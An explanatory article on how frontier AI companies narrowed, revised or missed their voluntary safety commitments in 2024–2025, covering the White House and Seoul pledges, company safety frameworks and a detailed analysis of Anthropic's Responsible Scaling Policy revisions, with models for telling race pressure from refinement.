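# Weakened, revised and missed voluntary AI safety commitments, 2024–2025

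## What the companies promised and who could change it

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a public promise that an AI company makes without being legally required to. In 2023 and 2024, the companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made many such promises to governments and the public. They promised to test new models for severe dangers, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, to publish the results, and to hold a model back if its safeguards were not ready. During 2024 and 2025, several companies rewrote or narrowed their promises, kept them late, or did not keep them.

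Competition is an obvious explanation for the weakened and missed commitments, since a company that takes a precaution its rivals skip may fall behind. Another is that some of the original rules may have been bad, because nobody had run such a policy before. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what each company promised and who had the authority to change it. The companies made some promises jointly, to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and the rest in their own policies.

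### The White House commitments, July 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments, which the Biden administration published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Eight more companies signed in September 2023 and Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen companies.

Two of the eight commitments matter most for what came later. The companies promised red-teaming, in which testers inside and outside the company try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. The tests were to cover biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, the control of physical systems, a model's ability to copy itself, and bias. The companies also promised to publish a report on every significant new model that the commitments covered, including its safety evaluations, important limitations and adversarial test results.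 The other six commitments were looser. The companies agreed to share information about risks with governments and each other, guard model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, so whoever steals them has the model), reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated audio and images, research societal risks, and use AI to work on problems like cancer and climate change.

The commitments had a narrower scope than the headlines suggested. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which then consisted of GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others. Read strictly, this meant a company did not have to report on a new model that only matched a rival's. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen signatories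 on their public record. They point out that the White House reworded the scope in September 2023 to compare new models with the signing company's own most advanced model. Neither the July scope nor the reporting commitment set a date for the report, so it could come out before, with or after the model.

### The Seoul commitments, May 2024

On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had signed a second joint promise, the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK government, 2024). Nine of them had already signed the White House commitments. The other seven were xAI, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Zhipu.ai, and two from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, bringing the total to twenty (MLex, 2025).

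Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a policy for testing models for severe risks and acting on the results, by the next summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025. Some companies missed that deadline. In the framework, each company had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how it would keep risks below them, and say what it would do if a model reached one. The signatories also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold.

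That is the strongest sentence in either joint promise, but how much it restricts a company depends on the threshold. Each company sets its own, with input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", and could set it so high that it would never have to stop.

The wording on openness is softer still. The companies undertook to "provide public transparency" on how they carry out the commitments, "except insofar as doing so would increase risk" or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They make that judgment themselves, though they should still share the withheld details with trusted actors such as their home governments, again "as appropriate". A separate paragraph on outside involvement in testing and oversight says companies must explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing the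 risks of their models. A company that involves no outsiders can therefore keep this promise, as long as it says so.

### How a safety framework works

The company frameworks are older than the Seoul promise. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), that September, and OpenAI followed in December with a beta of its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind's is called the Frontier Safety Framework. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

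Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, describes how staff check whether a new model could do serious harm, for example by guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. They first ask whether the model is notably more capable than the last one they tested thoroughly. It qualifies if it performs as though it had four times the effective computing power in training (a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more chips), or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements have accumulated. If so, they run the full assessment, in which they map how an attacker would proceed and test whether the model can supply what the attacker lacks. They test a version without the safety training that makes it refuse, because an attacker might get around the refusals or steal the weights.

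The threshold is called CBRN-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. If Anthropic cannot show that a model is far enough below the threshold, it has to act as though the model had reached it.

Crossing it moves the model from ASL-2 to ASL-3. These are AI Safety Levels, Anthropic's numbered tiers of required safeguards, and ASL-2 is the baseline. ASL-3 has two parts:

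- The deployment standard concerns misuse. Anthropic must show by red-teaming that attackers are highly unlikely to get dangerous help out of the model consistently, that it can spot and fix new ways round the safeguards quickly, and that it is monitoring for them.
- The security standard concerns theft. Anthropic must protect the weights against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and other attackers short of a state that targets it specifically. The company expected this to take roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees.

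These criteria leave the choice of tools open. In October 2024 Anthropic also described the tools it had in mind, such as automated classifiers that can block a user's request or the model's answer as it is being generated, but it labelled those descriptions non-binding. So Anthropic could replace one filter with another without changing the policy, as long as the new one met the criteria.

The staff then describe the safeguards in a report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee whose job is to see that the policy works, decide whether the safeguards are good enough and tell the board before the release. If the safeguards are not ready, the two may approve interim measures that give the same level of assurance, such as blocking the model's answers in one field. If those measures fail, Anthropic must replace the model with a weaker one or, if the problem is security,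 delete the model's weights. It must also pause the training of any equally or more capable model until the security standard is in place. Anthropic expected to need these stronger steps rarely.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the same structure. It classes a model as "High" capability if the model gives novices meaningful help towards a known biological or chemical threat. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy such a model until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risk.

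"Help" has to be measured against a baseline, and the companies chose different ones. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has the tools available in 2021. Anthropic (2024), in version 2.0 of its policy, used the online resources available in 2023 and assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. All three baselines are fixed. If a company instead compared its model with rivals' current models, the same model would seem to add very little, and a threshold could become harder to reach even if its stated number stayed the same.

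### What a model card is for

A model card, which some companies call a system card, is the document a company publishes with a model to report the model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Customers use it to judge what the model is fit for. Companies make the decisions in the example above internally, so the card is also one of the few ways for outsiders to learn whether Anthropic or OpenAI ran the tests it promised and why it decided that release was safe.

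Companies differ in how firmly they commit to publishing safety information. Anthropic includes model cards for "significant new models" among its baseline ASL-2 measures. It also promises summaries of its capability and safeguards reports when it deploys a model. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results for each risk category it tracks, and its reasons for releasing the model, but only for "major deployments" and with redactions where it thinks them necessary. Amazon promises to publish its information "in connection with the launch". Words like "significant" and "major" let the company decide which models get a card. A card published weeks after a model's release comes too late for anyone who wanted to check the safety case before people started using the model.

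### Who can change the promises

The White House commitments contain no procedure for amending them. The companies said only that they "intend" the commitments to remain in effect until regulation covers substantially the same issues. A company could stop following them without anyone's approval. Wang and colleagues note that the commitments stayed in place when President Trump rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI.

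At Seoul, the signatories said that their approaches "may evolve" and promised to explain such changes, "including their reasons, through public updates". No outside body has to approve a change. A company can loosen its framework and still keep its promise if it announces the change, gives a reason, and retains the thresholds and other required elements. It breaks the promise if it makes a material change without announcing it, even if the change is sensible.

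In practice, each company can amend its own commitments, and Anthropic has the most formal procedure for doing so. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board of directors approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In 2023, Anthropic described the trust as an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company, who could select and remove part of the board and, in time, a majority of it. The trustees cannot veto a policy change, and their main power is over who sits on the board. Anthropic also promised to record every difference from the previous version of the policy in a change log.

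Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the ninth version in under three years, has the same chain of approval. The publication deadline has loosened slightly. In 2024 Anthropic committed to publishing a new version before any change took effect, and it now commits to publishing on or before the day the change takes effect. The commitments can also change less visibly, without an amendment, because the Responsible Scaling Officer has the authority to make "judgment calls" on what the policy means.

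All twelve frameworks that METR compared include provisions for revising them. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership can accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision. Google DeepMind and Microsoft describe fewer checks. Google DeepMind sends updates to "the appropriate corporate governance bodies". Microsoft sends them to its Chief Responsible AI Officer and publishes them "where appropriate", which is hard to reconcile with the commitments it signed in Seoul. Magic, a small coding company, is stricter on one point, since it needs its board's approval and input from outside advisers to raise the threshold at which its precautions begin.

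Companies faced no penalty for breaking any of these promises, and the White House set up no way to monitor whether they kept the ones they had made to it. Anthropic committed to a roughly annual outside review of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether the outcome was safe. The Biden administration had called its commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the Seoul text in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) and added that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it.

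California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and justify any material change within 30 days. In the European Union, companies that sign the Code of Practice under the AI Act must keep a framework, log how and why they change it, and give the EU's AI Office access to the full text. Anthropic and OpenAI handle these duties in documents separate from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic still calls voluntary, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI designed its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, to meet the legal baseline, and keeps the Preparedness Framework for, among other things, practices that OpenAI (2026) describes as going beyond the law.

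## How to tell race pressure from refinement

The companies can amend most of these promises themselves, so a weaker rule does not show why a company weakened it. At least three explanations besides competition and bad rules are worth considering, and several can be true of the same change.

### Five explanations

Race pressure is the incentive to drop a precaution because rivals who do not take it would gain ground. Executives who still care about safety can feel this pressure if they believe that pausing would make nobody safer, because a more careless rival would take the lead. Anthropic gave this kind of reason in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

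A refinement is a change a company makes because experience showed that a rule was unclear, unworkable or aimed at the wrong thing. The first frameworks were untested, so faults were likely. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), a study of treaties, argues that drafters cannot foresee many of the situations their words will have to cover, and that more detail does not solve this because precise rules create loopholes that someone then has to close. Anthropic describes its approach as "iterative" and says it has "continued to refine" its policy.

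A company has over-promised if it could never have met its original commitment. In a refinement, it could have followed the old rule but had good reason not to. Holden Karnofsky argued for Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and was not at the company when it made the original commitments. He considers the old strategy of specific commitments an error, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic also cited competition as a reason for the rewrite. Over-promising and competition are hard to separate here, because a promise to stop unilaterally may be impossible to keep precisely because rivals have not made it.

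A company can miss a commitment through neglect or lack of staff, without anyone deciding to break it. A report can come out late because the three people who could write it were busy. Chayes and Chayes found that states often break treaties because they lack money, expertise or administrative capacity. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) borrows the idea of "structural secrecy" from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's work on the Challenger disaster. Specialisation keeps any one part of a large organisation from seeing how far the whole has drifted from its rules. The people who write a change log record the changes they meant to make and miss others.

 

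The last explanation is legal or political exposure. A promise to pause training carries little legal risk in a voluntary policy, but much more in a document that a state can enforce. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the voluntary frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, so companies had a motive to loosen their wording once they saw the laws coming. Companies also have less reason to keep a promise when the government that asked for it loses interest. Because this explanation covers both more government attention and less, it can fit almost any change unless it is tied to a dated event, such as a new law or a change of administration.

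### When a promise holds

Suppose a company has promised a precaution that delays a release by *d* weeks, and each week of delay harms the company by *v*. Breaking the promise harms it by *k*, which includes lost trust, resignations and trouble with regulators. The company keeps the promise if *k* is greater than *d* × *v*.

In an invented example, *k* is $200 million and *d* is six weeks. If rivals can release models and win customers during the delay, *v* might be $50 million a week. The delay then costs $300 million, which is more than *k*, and the company drops its promise. If rivals have to follow the same rule, *v* might be $20 million a week. The delay then costs $120 million, and the company keeps its promise, though its executives and values are the same in both cases. The tipping point is a *v* of about $33 million a week.

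*v* stays above zero when rivals hold back, because even a company with no competitors would want to start selling. If *k* were only $100 million, this company would break its promise in both cases, so race pressure would not be the reason. Race pressure explains a broken promise only if the company would have kept it had its rivals been under the same rule.

The other explanations affect the calculation differently. If the company has too few testers, *d* is longer. At twelve weeks, the delay costs $240 million even at the lower *v*, and the company drops the promise. If the company over-promised, it could not keep the promise however long it delayed. Refinement does not depend on the calculation, because the company would want to change the rule even if waiting cost nothing.

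A company can also rewrite a rule before breaking it, which usually costs less than an open breach, and less still if nobody notices the rewrite. If a rewrite costs $80 million in lost trust, it is worthwhile even when *v* is $20 million.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, used similar reasoning against Chayes and Chayes. States may keep most of their treaties only because most treaties require little of them. In their worked example on tariffs, two periods of retaliation are enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37 per cent. Similarly, an AI company's good record on easy promises is poor evidence about how it will handle demanding ones. Companies under race pressure should also break their demanding promises first, and a company that misses an easy one is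 more likely to have been careless.

### What the theory of races adds

The inequality takes *v* as given, while race models are meant to explain how rivals' choices set it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Cutting *s* slightly makes a team more likely to win, but also makes a disaster more likely if it wins.

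If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, these two effects balance at a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams. The range of possible capabilities is *μ*, and when it is high, skill matters more than corner-cutting. Enmity, *e*, runs from 0, for a team that does not mind who wins, to 1, for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half and five teams choose one fifth, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent. If the two teams can see each other's capabilities, the chance is 67 per cent rather than 50, because a leader with a close second has to cut corners to stay ahead.

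These results depend on the assumption that safety slows a team down. *To regulate or not* (2019), another race model, also assumes that safe developers pay a cost and move more slowly than unsafe ones. Such models show what would happen if the trade-off were real and steep, but they cannot show that it is.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much racing speeds up AI development, using a model that treats each lab as a single decision-maker. In the model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule they would take 69 months. One lab that slows down alone achieves much less than the common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. Competition is only part of the problem, because each lab also bears only part of the danger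 it creates. The contest for commercial leadership accounts for 65 per cent of the extra risk from racing, or 44 per cent if Gan assumes a lower starting risk. Gan set the strength of that contest so that the labs would put half their computing power into research, so the result partly reflects that choice. The model also holds safety effort fixed, so it bears more on *v* than on why a company would drop a particular test.

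Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so each lab gains as much as before by going faster.

Experiments on this are scarce. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired people in a game where a safe move advanced a player one step and an unsafe move one and a half. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Players were no more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, contrary to the researchers' prediction, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high after the opponent had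 just made one. Players who fell behind also took more risks, although that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, and companies have boards and legal departments that players in a game do not. The results are therefore only suggestive evidence that people copy a rival's unsafe choices.

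*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites Ford's plan to design and build a new car in 25 months and Boeing's hurry to match Airbus with a more fuel-efficient airliner as examples of competition making companies less careful. But cases remembered because they ended badly cannot show how often this happens. Competition can also make companies more careful, since customers avoid products that hurt them. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that this discipline is much weaker for catastrophes that fall on people other than the customer. If so, race pressure should weaken safeguards against biological weapons more than it weakens a model's everyday reliability.

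### Broken promises without a technology race

The chemical industry's experience suggests that voluntary promises can fail without any race to build a new technology. In 1989, after a gas leak at Bhopal in India had killed thousands of people, the main American trade association for chemical makers set up the Responsible Care programme. Its members adopted six codes covering more than a hundred practices, set their own targets and graded their own progress. The association had not expelled anyone for falling short when King and Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

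King and Lenox found that the programme's members cut their emissions no faster than non-members. In some estimates members were slower, but the difference was not statistically significant once the analysis allowed for fixed differences between firms. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, objected that firms that join may differ from those that do not, and that too few plants had changed status to support a definite conclusion. After correcting for this, they found that members' plants did not reduce their pollution relative to comparable plants, and by some measures polluted more.

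The association made third-party certification compulsory from 2005, but this did not obviously help. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible average effect on emissions, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found none on accidents. These results should temper hopes for audits of AI companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends independent verification of safety claims, but audits may change little if the auditor can only report failures.

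The American nuclear industry did better. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees that credits the industry's own safety body with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The industry had few companies, regulation had reduced competition between them, and a government regulator backed the scheme. The safety body twice passed its findings to that regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, similarly found that firms with facilities under the Clean Air Act kept their promises more often when regulators closely watched both them and their competitors. Firms were also more likely to keep promises made without an explicit threat of sanctions, which a pure calculation of costs does not explain.

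A broken AI commitment is weak evidence of a race, because promises without penalties often fail anyway. When Wang and colleagues scored companies on the White House commitments, OpenAI, one of the companies racing hardest, scored highest with 83 per cent, and Apple scored lowest with 13 per cent. If race pressure alone explained broken commitments, one would expect the reverse. However, the scores measure only what companies disclosed, and OpenAI had more to disclose.

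### Why timing is weak evidence

A company under race pressure has most reason to weaken a rule just before a release, when the rule is about to constrain it. For example, Anthropic amended its policy eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. It is unclear how strongly such timing suggests race pressure.

This example starts with even odds between race pressure and refinement. It assumes that 40 per cent of changes made under pressure come in the fortnight before a release, compared with 10 per cent of refinements (these figures are also invented). That timing is four times as likely under pressure, so if a change comes in that fortnight, the odds of pressure become 4 to 1, or an 80 per cent chance.

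But a release is also when staff first have to apply the rule to a real model and discover its flaws. If 30 per cent of refinements come in that fortnight, the ratio falls from four to four-thirds. Starting from even odds, the probability of race pressure is then 57 per cent, barely better than a coin toss. Someone who started at 3 to 1 against race pressure would reach 57 per cent with the higher ratio but only 31 per cent with the lower one. Timing also does little to identify an over-promise, since a company has to meet an impossible rule at a release too.

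The rule's replacement is better evidence. A company repairing a bad rule still wants what the rule was for, so the new version should have a comparable trigger and consequence. Suppose that companies fail to provide a comparable replacement in 60 per cent of changes made under pressure and 20 per cent of refinements. Finding such a gap then triples the odds of pressure, and combining this with the factor of four-thirds for timing takes even odds back up to 4 to 1 in favour of pressure. Multiplying the two factors is valid only if the timing and the gap are independent among changes with the same explanation. The company's other documents also need checking, because a commitment removed from the framework may have moved to one of them.

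The direction of change matters more across a whole revision than for a single rule. Race pressure gives a company no reason to tighten any rule, while experience should show that some rules were too lax and others too strict. Zhu counts a change as material if it alters a commitment's scope or threshold, who must act, how binding it is, what the company discloses, or what follows from a result.

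On disclosure, Zhu asks whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision would learn that a commitment had changed, and in which direction. One undisclosed change may be an oversight. But if structural secrecy caused the omissions, companies would leave out improvements about as often as retreats. A company that mostly leaves out retreats is probably protecting its image, whether or not competition caused the retreats.

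A company's stated reason for a change deserves some weight if the company names a specific fault that outsiders can check. A general remark about learning from experience would fit any change. A reference to rivals is more telling, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". But a company may also mention rivals to argue for regulation, or that its own safeguard adds little when others have already released similar models. Not mentioning them proves little, since few companies like to admit that competition made them less careful.

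### The tests

Six questions help to sort a weakened or missed promise:

- How close was the change to a release, and had staff applied the rule before?
- Did the company only loosen its commitments, or did it tighten some as well?
- Would a reader of the company's own account learn what had changed, and in which direction?
- Did the company give a specific reason that outsiders can check, such as a fault in the rule or a new law?
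- Did something of equal force replace the rule?
- Did the company mention what its rivals were doing?

The answers about replacement and rivals should usually carry the most weight, and the answer about timing the least.

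## Anthropic's changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, 2024–2025

According to Zhu, Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and no other company has published more than five versions of its own framework. Anthropic keeps the old versions online, so anyone can compare the wording. Version 1.0 took effect on 19 September 2023, and Anthropic replaced it with a complete rewrite, version 2.0, on 15 October 2024. Versions 2.1 (31 March 2025) and 2.2 (14 May 2025) changed only a few passages, but critics cited both as evidence that Anthropic was breaking its commitments.

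### How often to test, and how much margin to leave

In version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic designed its tests to stop training before a model became dangerous. Staff had to test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold, including during training. They also had to test every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. Anthropic aimed to set the tests so that a model would trigger them at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous, a margin it called a buffer.

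Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, so that it triggers the tests at 100. At 99 units it passes, and the next test comes at 396. It triggers the tests there, and training stops well short of 600. If it triggered the tests only at 600, it could pass at 599 and reach almost 2,400 before the next test.

In version 2.0, Anthropic kept the fourfold rule, lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, and removed the sixfold buffer. Staff now had to argue that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold, even with improvements that a moderately resourced group could make to it, and to forecast informally how its results would change before the next round of tests. Anthropic wrote in the change log that testing every three months had led teams to test often at the expense of thoroughness, and that the science was too immature to say how large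 the buffer should be.

The two changes compound each other. In a footnote, Anthropic estimated informally that improvements made after a model's main training increased effective compute threefold each year, or about 1.3-fold in three months and 1.7-fold in six. A model that stayed just under the fourfold rule until the next scheduled test could therefore gain about 5.3-fold under the old three-month interval, which the buffer would have covered, but about 6.9-fold under the new six-month interval, which it would not. These figures are rough, and the Responsible Scaling Officer can order a full assessment at any time.

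### The four lapses

Anthropic had fallen short of both rules before it changed them. When it published version 2.0, Anthropic reported that a review of the policy's first year had found four lapses:

- **Late tests.** Staff finished the latest round of tests three days after the three-month interval ended. Anthropic said the delay had allowed them to do better work.
- **Substituted tasks.** Version 1.0 listed five placeholder tasks for testing autonomy, such as writing a computer worm. Staff used different tasks without first amending the policy, which one reading of an ambiguous passage required.
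- **Weak elicitation.** Some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as having it reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers.
- **No measured buffer.** In one area of risk, which Anthropic did not name, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. They relied on observation and rough predictions.

Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. That is easy to accept for the late tests, and also for the substituted tasks, because Anthropic had warned in version 1.0 that the tasks would almost certainly change. The weak elicitation is more serious. If testers get less out of a model than an attacker could, the model looks safer than it is, and Anthropic had promised to test with close to its best techniques. It responded by keeping track of gaps in elicitation, and it relaxed the rules on test timing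 and the buffer.

Anthropic deserves credit for reporting its own failures, but outsiders cannot tell whether it reported all of them. Anthropic noted in version 2.0 that nobody had yet carried out an external compliance review of a policy like this one.

The longer interval looks mainly like a refinement. Staff had worked under the old rule for a year, and Anthropic announced the change, gave a specific reason for it and kept a fixed limit, though a looser one. But a three-day delay does not explain doubling the interval. More testers would also have relieved the teams, so a shortage of staff probably contributed. Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet a week after version 2.0, but the timing is weak evidence of a link because Anthropic had changed many unrelated rules on the same day as the interval.

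Anthropic over-promised with the buffer, because it committed to a number it did not know how to measure. It would have had this problem even without competitors. It announced the removal openly but replaced the buffer with a weaker requirement. A model now has to be "sufficiently far" below a threshold, and Anthropic decides how far that is.

### What triggers ASL-3, and what ASL-3 requires

Under version 1.0, a model reached ASL-3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially easier, or if it showed early signs of being able to survive and copy itself without human help. Anthropic planned to test for these signs with tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, and passing half the tasks was enough for ASL-3.

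In version 2.0, Anthropic turned this trigger into a "checkpoint". If a model could do a wide range of software tasks of that length, the company would test it further and "aim" to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly in place. Anthropic said it had chosen the old trigger to have some threshold while it learned more about the threat. It no longer believed that these abilities called for ASL-3.

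Anthropic also added a threshold for AI research. A model reaches it by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or by dramatically speeding up AI progress, which Anthropic defined as two years of average progress in one year. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had been growing about 35-fold a year, so this speed-up corresponds to roughly thousandfold growth in a year.

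Refinement explains this change better than race pressure does. Anthropic said openly that it had loosened the autonomy trigger, and a company responding to race pressure would have no reason to add a threshold for a danger it had previously discussed only in early thoughts about ASL-4. Still, the research threshold is much harder to reach than the old trigger, and outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's judgment that models between the two do not need ASL-3.

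Anthropic also made the ASL-3 safeguards less specific. In version 1.0, it expected experts to spend at least "many dozens of hours" red-teaming each topic, and it promised that records of prompts and responses would be kept for at least 30 days. In version 2.0, it described the results the safeguards had to achieve and left out the numbers. This too is a reasonable refinement, but it makes compliance harder to check, because an auditor now has to judge whether attackers are "highly unlikely" to succeed instead of counting days of records.

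In version 1.0, Anthropic promised ASL-3 security strong enough that even states could not steal a model's weights "without significant expense". In version 2.0, it excluded states that target the company specifically, because a model at this level should not add much to what such a state can already do. The change is defensible, but Anthropic's description of it was misleading. In the change log, the company said only that it had "clarified which actors are in and out of scope", not that it had weakened the standard.

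### Did the pledge to pause become weaker?

In version 1.0, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its ability to build more capable models exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. Zhu compared versions 1.0 and 2.0 and counted 47 of the original 73 commitments as weakened, removed or moved to another document. Zhu counts a promise as weakened when it becomes looser in one respect and stricter in another, as the pledge to pause did.

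The policy became looser in three respects, the most important of which is when a pause begins. Under version 1.0, if a model triggered an early-warning test, Anthropic had to stop training it at once unless the stronger safeguards were ready. If staff then concluded that the test had been too cautious, training could resume only after they wrote new tests and the board approved an amended policy. Under version 2.0, Anthropic acts when it can no longer show that a model is far enough below the threshold. Without the buffer, this may happen later than under version 1.0.

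The interim measures, also new, let Anthropic substitute temporary safeguards of equal strength, such as storing the model weights on an isolated network. When several substitutes would work, Anthropic chooses the ones that change the customer's experience least. The executives who approve the measures must share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but they do not have to publish it.

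Anthropic also promised less preparation for a pause. In 2023 it committed to managing its "plans and finances" so that it could afford one, but in 2024 it committed only to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about a pause. A company that has not budgeted for a pause will find it harder to go through with one.

The pledge became stricter in other respects. Under version 1.0, if a model overshot the next level during training, Anthropic had to lock down the weights, and senior staff would then discuss whether to delete them. Under version 2.0, Anthropic must delete the weights if it cannot secure them adequately even with interim measures. Version 1.0 also required Anthropic to stop offering a model to new customers if it proved more capable than tests had indicated, but Anthropic expected that it would rarely need to withdraw the model. Version 2.0 requires withdrawal if Anthropic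 cannot make the model safe enough.

Versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 all kept the central restriction, a ban on training equally or more capable models until ASL-3 security is in place, in identical wording. Read literally, the ban applies even when interim measures are in place. Anthropic dropped the pledge only in version 3.0, in February 2026, so what happened in 2024 is fairly described as a weakening rather than an abandonment.

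In its change log, Anthropic did not mention the interim measures, the removal of financial planning, or a new footnote that allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. It wrote that it was "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards, which was broadly true but did not disclose the looser terms.

Much of this change was sensible. Version 1.0 did not allow a temporary safeguard to replace the permanent one, even if it worked just as well, and even a company without competitors would have wanted to fix that. But race pressure also gives a company a reason to make a pause less likely, and the new footnote shows that Anthropic was thinking about its rivals when it rewrote the policy. Race pressure probably played some part in the change, though a smaller one than the wish to improve the policy.

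### The promise to define ASL-4

In 2023, Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 but did not try to write rules for models far beyond those it had. It compared this approach to "building the airplane while flying it". It promised to keep its definitions one level ahead of its models from then on. In particular, it would define the capabilities that would call for ASL-4, and the tests that would give warning of them, before it continued training any model that had triggered the ASL-3 tests.

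Anthropic removed this promise in version 2.0 without recording the removal in the change log. It instead said it would add ASL-4 capability thresholds to the policy and test any ASL-3 model against these "forthcoming" thresholds before deploying it. This moved the deadline from training to deployment, and Anthropic no longer promised to define the warning tests in advance.

Anthropic acknowledged the change five months later, in the change log of version 2.1. It wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, and to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it.

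Anthropic was less candid in the summary on its website. It described version 2.1 as "minor updates" and reported the new promise, but did not say that it had dropped the old one. Readers could learn that only from the last page of the policy.

The journalist Garrison Lovely drew wider attention to the matter on 22 May 2025, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. He wrote in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that Anthropic had changed the meaning of its safety levels in October 2024. "ASL-3" could describe either a model or a set of safeguards in version 1.0 of the policy, but has described only the safeguards since version 2.0.

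After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the company had also promised warning tests in 2023 and that the policy lacked them. Lovely corrected the article to say that Anthropic had disclosed the change in a document linked from its version history, though not on the page itself.

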